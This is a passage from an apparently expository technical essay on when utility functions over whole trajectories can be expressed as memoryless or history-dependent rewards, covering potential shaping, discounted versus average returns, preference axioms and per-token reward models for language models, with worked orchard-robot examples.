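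In *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (Nasrin, 2026), an agent edits a persistence diagram, a summary of the shapes in a data set, by adding, moving or deleting one point at a time. Nasrin gives a reward of either −J at the end, where J measures the diagram's distance from its target, or the decrease in J at each edit. Nasrin notes that these decreases telescope to the total decrease in J only when the episode is finite and undiscounted. For discounted returns, Nasrin suggests giving the reward at the end, or adding potential shaping if the agent needs earlier feedback.

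### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

r′_t = r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the set of best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) recounts this result.

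On the trip, the robot passes through four states: at the first tree with no apples, at the first tree with one apple, at the distant tree with one apple, and at the distant tree with five. Give them potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 0. The shaped rewards are

- step 0: 1 + (1/2)·2 − 0 = 2
- step 1: 0 + (1/2)·4 − 2 = 0
- step 2: 4 + (1/2)·0 − 4 = 0

and their discounted return is 2, as before. This works because each intermediate potential again appears twice. The robot gains γΦ(s_{t+1}) on arriving in a state at step t and loses Φ(s_{t+1}) on leaving it at step t+1. After discounting, both have size γ^(t+1)·Φ(s_{t+1}), so they cancel. Over T steps this leaves

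G′ = G + γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

With finitely many states, the potentials are bounded, so the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) goes to zero on an endless trace. On a trace that ends, the designer removes the term by giving the final state a potential of 0. If the starting state has a potential of 0 too, every return stays the same. If the starting potential is 2 instead, the trip's rewards become 0, 0, 0, and every return from that start falls by 2.

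The potentials 2 and 4 in the example are the discounted rewards still to come, so the reward for the first step already includes the discounted value of all later rewards. When the distant tree carries four apples only half of the time, the potentials can be the expected values, 1 and 2. The rewards are then 1.5 and 0, followed by 2 if the robot finds the apples or −2 if it doesn't, which corrects for the difference between the actual and expected reward. The discounted returns are 2 and 1 respectively, the same as without shaping (own working).

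Nasrin's example potential, Φ = −J, usually breaks the condition on final states, because J is usually not zero when the editing stops. An extra −γ^T·J then remains in the return. If all episodes have the same length and the agent also receives −J at the end, the extra term does no harm, because both terms favour a small final J. If episode lengths vary, it can change the best policy. Setting the final potential to 0 avoids the problem, but then the shaping terms alone cannot express the goal, because they add up to the same number on every trace from a given start (own working).

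### Memoryless rewards that agree under a fixed rule

Potential shaping changes neither the accumulation rule nor the memory that the reward needs. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the owner insists on a discounted sum and a memoryless reward, any freedom apart from shaping has no effect on behaviour.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a next state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and infinitely long traces. A task that ends can be represented with a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Two reward functions then give the same return to every possible trace from a starting state exactly when potential shaping turns one into the other, with a potential of 0 at all starting and terminal states. The two may differ in any way on transitions that the agent can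 never reach.

The telescoping formula proves that such shaping preserves returns. To prove the converse, suppose that R and R′ give the same return to every trace from a starting state. Take any reachable state s, a route of n steps that leads there from a start, and any continuation. The return of the whole trace is the return of the route plus γ^n times the return of the continuation. The whole trace has the same return under R and R′, so

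G(continuation) − G′(continuation) = (G′(route) − G(route))/γ^n.

The right-hand side does not involve the continuation, so the difference on the left is the same for every continuation from s. Call it Φ(s). For a starting state the route can be empty, and Φ(s) is 0. Now let the continuation begin with a transition from s to s′. Its return is R(s, a, s′) plus γ times the return from s′, and similarly for R′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

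Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to the formula for shaping.

The freedom therefore amounts to one number for each reachable state that is neither a starting state nor terminal. In the two loops between rows of trees, the robot starts at the gate, so the free numbers are the potentials at the ends of the near and far rows. The owner could delay the reward for the near row's apple until the robot returns to the gate, but the reward would have to be 1/γ instead of 1 to offset the discounting. If the robot might start in any state, no freedom remains on reachable transitions (own working). The freedom exists because a utility function scores only whole traces. It also disappears if the returns of all fragments of traces must agree, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because a single step is a fragment and its return is its reward.

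If there are again finitely many states, two memoryless reward functions give the same average return to every possible trace exactly when they have equal totals around every reachable *cycle* (own working). A cycle is a sequence of transitions that returns to the state where it began.

The totals must agree because a trace can go to a given cycle and repeat it for ever, and its average return is then the cycle's total divided by the cycle's length. Conversely, suppose all the cycle totals agree. In the first n steps of any trace, cutting out the cycle between two visits to the same state removes the same amount from both totals. Once no state appears twice, fewer steps remain than there are states, so the two totals differ by at most a fixed amount. The running means therefore differ by at most that amount divided by n, which goes to zero. So the two average returns agree, even when the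 running means have no limit and the owner uses the lower limit.

On the near loop, the reward pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) are all equivalent by this test. Reward can move between transitions without being rescaled, and the starting state has no special role. When every state can reach every other, equal cycle totals again amount to a form of potential shaping. Let D be the difference R′ − R, choose a reference state, and let Φ(s) be the total of D along any route from the reference state to s. All routes to s give the same total, because adding the same return route to each makes a cycle, and D totals 0 on every cycle. Extending a route by one transition shows that D(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping with γ = 1. If a transition is not part of any cycle, the agent makes it at most once, so its reward can take any value.

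Differences of potentials add up to zero around any cycle, which also limits the preferences a score can express. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider scores whose differences should match the log-odds that people prefer one response to another. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2, but the score differences add up to zero, so no score can match all three comparisons.

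### Weaker kinds of sameness

Two owners with different return functions may still make the same choices. The table lists the changes a designer can make to a memoryless reward under discounting without affecting various things that depend on it. The rows follow Skalse and colleagues' theorems, except the one on the order of policies, which combines several of their lemmas.

| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
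|---|---|
| Returns | shaping with potential 0 at every start |
| Order of gambles over traces | shaping with one common potential at every start; multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Order of traces | at least the changes that preserve the order of gambles, and more in some environments |
| Order of policies | at least any shaping, positive multiples, and changes that keep the expected reward of each action in each state |
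| Best policies | every change that leaves the same actions best in each state |

If two reward and accumulation pairs give equal returns, they are also equivalent in all the other senses. If they rank gambles the same way, they also rank traces the same way, because a trace that is certain to occur is a gamble with only one outcome. They also rank policies the same way, because each policy produces a gamble over traces, and so they have the same best policies. But ranking traces the same way does not imply ranking policies the same way, or vice versa.

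As seen earlier, squaring every return keeps the traces in order, but the owner is no longer indifferent between a certain 3 and an even chance of 5 or 1. Other changes keep every policy's expected return but alter the order of the traces. For example, the distant tree carries four apples half of the time, so giving a reward of 2 for every visit, whatever the robot finds, leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. But a trip that finds apples and one that doesn't, which had returns of 2 and 1, now both have a return of 1.5 (own working).

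A ranking of traces gives their order but not how much their returns differ, so it is not always enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons from a person who makes mistakes can provide more information than error-free ones. If the chance of a mistake depends in a known way on the difference between two returns, we can infer the size of that difference from how often the person makes mistakes. These noisy comparisons determine all returns up to an added constant. This result requires unlimited data and an exact model of the mistakes, so noisy comparisons may not be more informative in practice.

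Requiring only that the best policies stay the same constrains the rewards very little. Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the designer can assign any new value to each state, as long as the best actions achieve exactly that value in expectation and the other actions fall short of it by any amount. In an extreme case, all the new values are 0. At the gate with γ = 0.9, where the far row is best, the owner could give a reward of 0 for going to the far row, −1 for going to the near row and 0 for coming back. The best policy is the same as before, but the rewards no longer depend on the number of apples (own working).

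Skalse and colleagues leave the full set of permitted changes for policies in general as an open question. They suggest the question matters in practice because learning algorithms often do not find the best policy, and the reward must then rank the imperfect ones correctly.

The weaker kinds of sameness may also depend on the environment. A flat reward of 2 for visiting the distant tree is equivalent to the apple count only while the tree bears fruit half of the time. If it starts to bear fruit nine times out of ten, the expected count rises to 3.6 but the flat reward is still 2. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong general version of this for rewards learned from data that determine only the expected reward of each action in each state. If such a reward is then used where the transition probabilities have changed, the data are compatible with any expected reward for each state and action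 whose probabilities are new. Potential shaping still gives an equivalent reward when the probabilities change, because its terms cancel on each trace separately.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer might add the same constant c to every reward, for instance to make them all positive. In an endless task, this adds c/(1−γ) to every discounted return and c to every average return, so the returns change but every order in the table above stays the same. Skalse and colleagues note that, under discounting, adding a constant is a case of potential shaping in which every state has the same potential Φ. Since γΦ − Φ must equal c, that potential is −c/(1−γ).

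Adding a constant c to every reward can change the goal when traces vary in length. A plain sum over T steps changes by cT, which favours longer traces if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative. The three orchard traces show this effect (own working).

| Trace | Steps | Sum | Sum with c = 1 | Sum with c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tree | 3 | 5 | 8 | −1 |
| Steady picking | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
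| Early finish | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

With c = −2, the early finish moves from last place to first. It ranks above the distant tree once c is below −1, and above steady picking once c is below −1.5. An owner who subtracts two points per step to encourage speed may get a robot that stops working as soon as it can.

Discounting reduces the effect but does not remove it. At γ = 1/2, adding c to every reward raises the return of a three-step trace by 1.75c and that of a one-step trace by c. The original returns are 2 for the distant tree, 3.5 for steady picking and 3 for the early finish. The early finish overtakes steady picking when c is below −2/3, and the distant tree overtakes the early finish when c is above 4/3. Adding c does not change the ranking under the mean or the maximum, because each rises by exactly c whatever the length of the trace.

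The theorem on shaping is consistent with this, because a terminal state must have a potential of 0 and so cannot share the constant potential of the other states. If every other state has potential −c/(1−γ), shaping adds c to the reward at each step except the last, where it adds c/(1−γ). The extra amount on the last step, γc/(1−γ), is the discounted value of receiving c forever afterwards. With c = 1 and γ = 1/2, the trip's rewards become 2, 1, 6 and their discounted return is 4. The returns of all three traces rise by 2, so their order does not change (own working). A designer can therefore add a constant to the rewards of a task that ends without changing the order of the traces, as long as the last step also gets the extra amount.

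### A language model's score as a sum over tokens

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To train it on human feedback, developers commonly use a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them. Despite the name, its score is a utility in the sense used here, because it evaluates a whole trace. The usual training method gives this score as the reward at the last token and zero reward at every earlier token.

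Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, writes a reward model's score for a response as a sum of per-token terms. The term for token k is v_k − v_{k−1}, where v_k is the reward model's output after token k. The terms add up to the output after the last token, which is the score of the response. This result assumes that the reward model produces an output for every unfinished response, that the last token marks the end of the response, and that an empty response scores 0. Each term depends on all the text so far, so it is a memoryless reward only if the state includes all of that text.

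The per-token terms telescope without a discount, so they add up correctly whatever the intermediate outputs are. In ordinary reward models, these outputs are close to noise because training uses only the output at the last token. Nikulkov tested how often the output halfway through two responses identified the better one. Ordinary reward models built on seven different base models did this between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The per-token terms of such a model therefore give almost no information about which tokens were good.

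To make the terms informative, Nikulkov wants each intermediate output to equal the expected final score, given the text so far. The training method adds penalties for the gap between each intermediate output and the final one, and for jumps between neighbouring outputs. With the largest base model, accuracy halfway through the text rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the end stayed at about 93.5%. With a much smaller base model, halfway accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers contained 10 in place of 8, the output of a model trained this way fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

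In Nikulkov's tests, the outputs matched the expected scores only approximately. The expected score also depends on which policy generates the rest of the response, so the correct term for a token can differ between policies, although the sum stays the same. The assumption that the empty response scores 0 also fits poorly with this interpretation. If responses to a prompt score 5 on average, the expected score before the first token is 5, and setting it to 0 adds the prompt's 5 points to the first token's term (own working). This doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it makes the first term misleading.

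*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a response's score among its sentences, using shares that sum to one, and then divides each sentence's part among its tokens. With shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a score of 10 is split into 2, 5 and 3. The parts add up to exactly the original score, but the first sentence's share generally depends on what follows it, because the shares must sum to one over the finished response. The method uses the shares to weight one learning signal for the whole response, not as separate rewards.

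*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge. It estimates each token's contribution from the rate at which the log-probability of the judge's decision changes with that token's numerical representation. These contributions add up only approximately to the difference between the judge's output for the response and its output when all the representations are zero. This approximation can be poor when tokens interact. For example, if the output were the product of two numbers, 1 and 2, the estimated contributions would be 2 each and add up to 4, while the true difference is 2 (own working).

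All these methods let the term for a token depend on much or all of the response. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) makes the much stronger assumption that the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent tokens. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it restricts which goals the reward can represent. For example, no such sum can give 1 to three-token responses whose first and last tokens are the same and 0 to all others. If the middle token is fixed and the first and last tokens can each be A or B, any sum over adjacent pairs gives the responses with outer tokens AA and BB the same combined total as those with AB and BA, but the required totals are 2 and 0 (own working).

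## Which utilities can be split, and with what kind of reward

Every utility has a split if the owner can choose both the reward and the accumulation rule without restriction. With countably many possible transitions, the owner can give each one its own number as a reward. The list of rewards then identifies the trace, and the rule can look up the trace's utility in a table (own working). This is useless in practice, because the table is just the utility function itself. By contrast, the rewards for adjacent tokens were so simple that their sum could not represent a simple goal. Between these extremes, whether a split exists depends on how much of the past the reward can use, whether the rewards are bounded and whether the traces end.

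### Two picks that must match

Suppose the robot picks twice from a tree that bears red and green apples, and the owner can sell only a matching pair. The utility is 1 if both apples have the same colour and 0 otherwise. The state is the same before both picks because it does not include what the robot carries. A memoryless reward is therefore two numbers, x for picking red and y for picking green (own working).

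| Trace | Utility | Sum | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1 | 2x | (1+γ)x |
| green, green | 1 | 2y | (1+γ)y |
| red, green | 0 | x + y | x + γy |
| green, red | 0 | x + y | y + γx |

The rewards of the two matching traces total 2x + 2y, and so do those of the two mixed traces. But the utilities of the matching traces total 2 and those of the mixed traces total 0, so no choice of x and y can reproduce the utilities. With discounting, both reward totals are (1+γ)(x + y), which leads to the same contradiction. Adding a clock to the state lets the reward use different numbers at the two steps, but each pair of traces still contains one red and one green pick at each step, so the totals are still equal. Equal totals also rule out the weaker aim of ranking both matching traces above both mixed ones.

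A reward that depends on the first pick solves the problem. The owner gives a reward of 0 for the first apple and, if the second apple's colour matches, 1 for the second, or 1/γ under discounting. This reward is memoryless if the state records the first apple's colour.

### Turning utilities into rewards and back

*Utility versus Reward function* uses history-dependent rewards. It has four theorems on when an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the same policies as one that maximises expected utility.

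Two of the theorems cover agents that know how many steps they will take. Given a reward function, let the utility of a trace be the sum of its rewards. After any history, the expected utility is the reward so far plus the expected future reward. Later choices cannot change the reward so far, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the same policies as one that maximizes expected future reward. In the other direction, given a utility function, fix any policy and let V(h) be the expected utility of following it after history h. Let the reward at each step be the change in V. The future rewards then sum to the final utility minus the current V. Later choices cannot change the current V, so the two agents again choose the same policies.

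The other two theorems cover endless traces with a discount factor γ. The discounted return of a bounded reward function is a bounded utility. After m steps, the expected utility is a fixed amount plus γ^m times the expected discounted future reward, so both favour the same policies. To get a reward from a utility, one again divides the change in V after m steps by γ^m. This works if the utility *asymptotically ignores the future*, meaning that the effect of choices after step n on expected utility shrinks to zero as n grows. The rewards can be unbounded even if the utility is bounded.

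For a given γ, a utility is the discounted return of some bounded, history-dependent reward if and only if there is a constant C such that, for every n, any two traces with the same first n steps differ in utility by at most Cγ^n (own working). The condition is necessary because two such traces share their first n rewards, so if every reward has absolute value at most M, their returns differ by at most 2Mγ^n/(1−γ).

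To show that the condition is sufficient, we choose one continuation for every unfinished trace and let u_n be the utility of the actual trace's first n steps followed by their chosen continuation. The reward is u_1 at step 0 and (u_{n+1} − u_n)/γ^n at each later step n. The completed traces with utilities u_{n+1} and u_n share their first n steps, so these later rewards are at most C in size. The discounted sum of the first n rewards is u_n, which approaches the utility of the actual trace.

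The essay's example of a bounded utility with unbounded rewards is a weighted count of how often the agent chooses an action, with weights that fall more slowly than any γ^t. The weights could be 1/((t+1)(t+2)), which add up to 1 (own working). Choices from step n onwards can then change the utility by up to 1/(n+1), which eventually exceeds Cγ^n for any C and γ. At γ = 0.9, the reward for choosing the action at step 200 would have to be about 35,000.

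According to the essay, these equivalences require exact expected values, so they hold only for an agent with unlimited reasoning ability. Its practical advice is to use utility functions when we know the ideal outcomes and reward functions when we know the best local moves.

### Never choosing the other action

Some utilities do not ignore the future at all. In the essay's counterexample, the agent has two actions, a and b, and the utility is 1 if it always chooses a and 0 if it ever chooses b. An owner who wants a robot never to break a branch has this kind of utility. If V is calculated using a fixed policy that always chooses b, then V is 0 after every history, and so is every reward. The reward maximiser is then indifferent between all policies, although always choosing a has a utility of 1.

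A different fixed policy, always choosing a, gives a better result (own working). V is then 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards, so the only nonzero reward is −1/γ^m, received if the first b comes after m steps. The discounted return is −1 if the agent ever chooses b and 0 otherwise, which is the utility minus 1. But the penalty grows without limit as the first b comes later.

No bounded reward can match this utility under discounting. The utility of choosing a forever differs by 1 from that of choosing a for n steps and then b, however large n is, but the discounted returns get arbitrarily close as n grows. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of absolute value at most 1, the returns differ by less than 1 once n reaches 29.

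Bounded rewards can still make the right policy best. If the agent receives 1 for each a and 0 for each b, only the policy of always choosing a achieves the highest return, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. But the rewards may rank the other policies in the wrong order. For example, choosing b only once, at step 50, has a return of about 9.995 and a utility of 0. Its return ranks it above an even chance of always choosing a or always choosing b, which has an expected return of only 5 but an expected utility of 1/2.

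With the average return, bounded rewards can match the utility exactly. The agent receives 1 at every step until it first chooses b and 0 from then on. The average is 1 if it never chooses b and 0 if it does, since a finite number of early rewards doesn't affect the average. The reward depends only on whether b has occurred. If the reward ignored earlier choices, the average return would fail too, because choosing b once and then a for ever has the same average as choosing a for ever.

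### When a discounted return is also an average return

An agent can splice traces freely if it can follow any trace for any number of steps and then switch to any other trace. In that case, with bounded, memoryless rewards, the only return functions that are both discounted and average returns are constant (own working). An owner therefore cannot express any interesting goal both ways, even by choosing a different reward for each return.

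To prove this, suppose U is both an average return and a discounted return, and take any two traces x and y. Let z_n be the first n steps of x followed by all of y. As an average return, U does not depend on the first n steps, so U(z_n) = U(y) for every n. As a discounted return, U(z_n) approaches U(x) as n grows, because z_n and x share more and more of their early rewards. So U(x) = U(y). The proof still works if the discounted reward depends on history, as long as it is bounded.

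Free splicing is essential. Suppose the robot's first step takes it into one of two fenced orchards, which it can never leave. The owner assigns utility 1 to traces in the first orchard and 0 to traces in the second. An average return gives this utility with a reward of 1 per step in the first orchard, and a discounted return gives it with a reward of 1−γ per step there, starting with the step into the orchard.

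Allowing the average to use history changes the result. Every discounted return of bounded rewards is then also the average return of some bounded rewards (own working). At each step, the robot receives the running discounted total

ρ_t = r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^t·r_t.

These totals converge to the discounted return, so their running mean does too. If the original rewards are at most M in size, the new ones are at most M/(1−γ). For the far row of trees with γ = 1/2, the original rewards are 0, 2, 0, 2, … and the discounted return is 4/3. The new rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1.25, 1.25, … and their mean after 100 steps is about 1.31. A memoryless version would have to store the running total and the current discount weight in the state, which generally requires infinitely many states.

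The converse is false, because the utility of never choosing b is an average return but not a discounted return of bounded rewards. The average can therefore express strictly more goals than discounting can when rewards are bounded and may depend on history.

Even the average cannot express every bounded utility. Suppose the owner gives 1 to traces on which the robot visits its charging station infinitely often and 0 to all others, and the robot can always choose whether to go there. Suppose also that the average return of some reward equals this utility (own working). If the robot keeps visiting the station, its running mean must eventually exceed 2/3, because visiting for ever has a utility of 1. If it then stays away, the mean must eventually fall below 1/3, because staying away for ever has a utility of 0. A robot that switches each time the mean passes one of these levels visits the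 station infinitely often, so its utility is 1. But its running mean keeps moving between the two levels, so neither its limit nor its lower limit is 1. The same argument applies to plain and discounted sums, with the running total in place of the running mean.

This trace requires a policy that reacts to the running mean. Under a stationary policy in a finite environment, the owner could give a reward of 1 at step t if the robot visited the station within the last √t steps. If the robot keeps returning, then with probability 1 gaps that long eventually stop occurring, so the average reward is 1. If it stops returning, the average is 0 (own working). So a split can fail on some traces but still give the correct expected utility for every policy the owner is considering.

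### What expected utility already requires

The results so far start from a utility function. One can also start from preferences between gambles over traces and ask which preferences lead to a reward and a discount. Bowling and colleagues, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and Pitis all add conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Those axioms alone guarantee a utility function, but each axiom excludes some reasonable preferences.

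*Completeness* requires a judgement on every pair of gambles. Indifference counts as a judgement, but having no view does not. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. *Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. If three partners own the orchard and decide by majority, they may prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each partner's own ranking is consistent.

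*Independence* requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues point out that goals with constraints can violate it. Suppose the owner wants as many apples as possible but accepts at most one broken branch on average. Plan A yields 2 apples and breaks no branches, while plan B yields 6 apples and breaks 2 branches. The owner prefers A, because B exceeds the limit. If the robot stays at home half the time under either plan, A averages 1 apple and no broken branches, and B averages 3 apples and 1 broken branch, so the owner prefers B (own working).

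*Continuity* requires that if the owner ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who would not accept any risk of injury for more apples violates this. Suppose A is 3 apples, B is 2 apples and C is an injury. Every gamble with some chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B, so no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B (own working).

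Experiments by Kahneman, Tversky and others have shown that people often violate such axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is a separate matter from whether they can state it rationally. This reply does not answer the examples above, because those owners state their goals clearly and still violate an axiom.

### Axioms that give a reward and a discount

The next conditions restrict how a step can affect the value of what follows it. The table gives the utility of a step t followed by a trace τ under each condition. The utility of an empty trace is 0.

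| Condition | Utility of t followed by τ |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), with m(t) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference (Bowling and colleagues) | r(t) + γ(t)·u(τ), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | potential of the last state − potential of the first |

*Memorylessness* requires the owner's preference between two gambles from a given state to be the same whatever steps led there. Putting step t in front of every future therefore leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, which gives the formula, with m(t) as the factor and r(t) as the constant.

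The owner's preference for matching apples violates memorylessness, because the better second pick depends on the first. The formula would require m(red)·(x − y) = 1 and m(green)·(y − x) = 1, so one multiplier would have to be negative (own working). An owner who wants a varied harvest, and so prefers pears after a load of apples, has the same problem.

*Additivity* also requires that the past does not change how much is at stake in the future. Suppose that a wet path halves the value of every apple picked later, while a dry path does not (own working). The owner always prefers more apples, so memorylessness holds. On the dry path, an even chance of 4 or 0 apples' worth is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, where the 3 comes from a separate trip that avoids both paths. On the wet path, the 4 becomes 2 while the 3 stays the same, so the preference reverses, which additivity forbids.

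Ordinary discounting also breaks additivity, because each step reduces the weight of later steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover discounting by adding a chance of termination to the environment, which fits the interpretation of γ as the probability of surviving each step.

*Path-obliviousness* requires that only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that chess and freestyle swimming meet this condition, but gymnastics and figure skating don't, because judges score how the athlete performs. A reader's comment under *Utility versus Reward function* gives another example where the path matters, which is that we might think a world with happier people is better, but that killing everyone and replacing them with happier people is bad.

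*Temporal γ-indifference* sets the size of the multiplier directly. It requires that putting t in front of two gambles A and B shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ(t):

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)).

Bowling and colleagues express this without utility numbers, as indifference between two mixtures. One mixture gives tA with probability 1/(1+γ) and B otherwise, and the other gives tB with probability 1/(1+γ) and A otherwise. Suppose t is a walk with no reward, A is a harvest of 4 apples, B is nothing, and γ = 1/2. The first mixture has a two-thirds chance of a delayed harvest worth 2, and the second has a one-third chance of an immediate harvest worth 4, so both are worth 4/3 (own working). If B is the empty trace, the equation gives the formula in the table, with r(t) = u(t).

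The axiom excludes preferences in which a step makes everything after it matter more. For example, if an organic certificate doubles the price of every later apple, obtaining it has a multiplier of 2. Memorylessness allows this, but Bowling and colleagues require multipliers to be at most 1.

At the other end, they allow a multiplier of 0, after which nothing can change the utility. This can express the goal "never choose b" without any memory (own working). Action a has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and action b has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0. The total is −1 if the agent ever chooses b and 0 otherwise. A multiplier that varies between actions can therefore express a goal that a constant discount factor with bounded rewards cannot.

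### Pitis's axioms and the cliff

Pitis starts from preferences over *prospects*. A prospect is a state and a policy to follow from it, so all uncertainty about the future is still unresolved. He assumes these preferences do not depend on the time or the history, and adds three axioms to four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type.

The first additional axiom is the irrelevance of unrealisable actions. If two policies lead to identical behaviour from a state, the owner must be indifferent between them at that state. This excludes an owner who cares what the robot would do if a child ran into the orchard, even though no child ever will.

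*Dynamic consistency* requires that if one plan is better than another before an action, it is still better afterward. Impatient people often violate this. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a person prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days prefers $100 immediately to $110 a day later.

*Horizon continuity* requires that the distant future eventually stops mattering. If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then another, the utility must approach that of the first policy as n grows. This excludes the goal of never choosing b, because choosing a for n steps and then b has a utility of 0 for every n. It also excludes the average return, which depends only on the second policy (own working). Bowling and colleagues, who cover the average return, prefer one policy to another if its expected total is at least as high after every sufficiently large number of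 steps. This leaves some policies unranked. If one repeats the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and the other 0, 1, 1, 0, each total keeps overtaking the other for ever (own working).

Pitis derives from these axioms a reward plus a multiplier on the expected future utility. Both can depend on the state and action, and the multiplier may exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. He shows how a constant multiplier γ can fail with an example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes with jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the four routes imply −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, instead of 0 and 50, so the middle path wrongly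 ranks above the high path. Pitis proves that the order is wrong for every constant γ below 1.

He also proves that for any constant γ below 1, exactly one memoryless reward function reproduces the utility of the best policy and of every one-action deviation from it. Each reward is the highest utility achievable after taking the action minus γ times the expected highest utility from the next state. Like the reward of 1 for each a, this reward function identifies the best policy correctly but may rank others in the wrong order. Pitis considers this a potentially serious problem because an agent may never find the best policy.

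### Enlarging the state

Defenders of memoryless rewards can reply to any of these examples that the state was too small. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more of the past to the state when preferences depend on it. Bowling and colleagues let the designer's own observations define the state, and that state can include a *finite state machine*, which tracks the past using a fixed number of settings.

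Pitis constructs a sufficient state by grouping together histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over everything the agent might do next. Each group becomes a new state, so the preferences no longer depend on history. For the matching apples, this gives three states: nothing picked, red picked and green picked. But Pitis notes that the number of groups may be uncountably infinite even if the original environment is finite. A modest goal can also need many states. For the first-visit reward, 20 trees give more than a million combinations of visited trees (own working).

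The reply is correct for violations of memorylessness, but it greatly weakens the claim about memoryless rewards, because every reward is memoryless if the state can contain the whole history. The practical question is whether a small amount of memory is enough.

A larger state also cannot repair violations of independence or continuity. By contrast, Bowling and colleagues discuss a problem that it can overcome. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received. They conclude that this violates temporal γ-indifference, and that adding the first reward to the state can overcome the problem.

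This restores the best policy but not the full ranking (own working). Let the score be the mean minus 4 times the variance. Choosing the opposite always gives a total of 1, so its score is 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its score is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is lower. But a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1, so by independence an even chance of 1 or 2 should also be better than a certain 1. Therefore, no utility function on traces can give this ranking, however much memory the state contains.

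### Goals stated as policies

An owner may prefer to specify which policies are acceptable. A memoryless reward can easily express a single deterministic, stationary policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this with a reward of 1 when the action matches the policy and −1 when it doesn't. Abel and colleagues studied three more demanding kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of traces. They found that memoryless rewards can express many, but not all, tasks of each kind. Their algorithms construct a suitable reward, or report that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

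One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. Suppose the robot alternates between two trees and should pick from the left of one and the right of the other to keep its load balanced. If both acceptable policies are best under some reward, left and right must both be best at each tree. Picking left at both trees is then also best, although the owner rejects it.

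An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the general rule. A set of policies is the set of best policies for some memoryless reward exactly when it consists of all policies that use only allowed actions, with at least one action allowed in each state. The designer can express such a set by giving a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others. The rule excludes the task of always going in the same direction, whichever direction that is. It also excludes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability as the only best policy, because always playing rock would be equally good.

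In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither policy reaches. Bowling and colleagues observe that the two produce identical distributions of histories. No utility over traces can distinguish them, so the problem is not specific to memoryless rewards.

Several memoryless rewards together can describe more sets of policies than a single one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that they can describe any set of deterministic policies. In the balanced load example, the owner could require at least 40% of picks to come from the left and at least 40% from the right. Of the four deterministic, stationary policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both conditions (own working).

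### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) count a discounted, memoryless reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. They prove that a goal with several rewards reduces to a single reward only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of those rewards.

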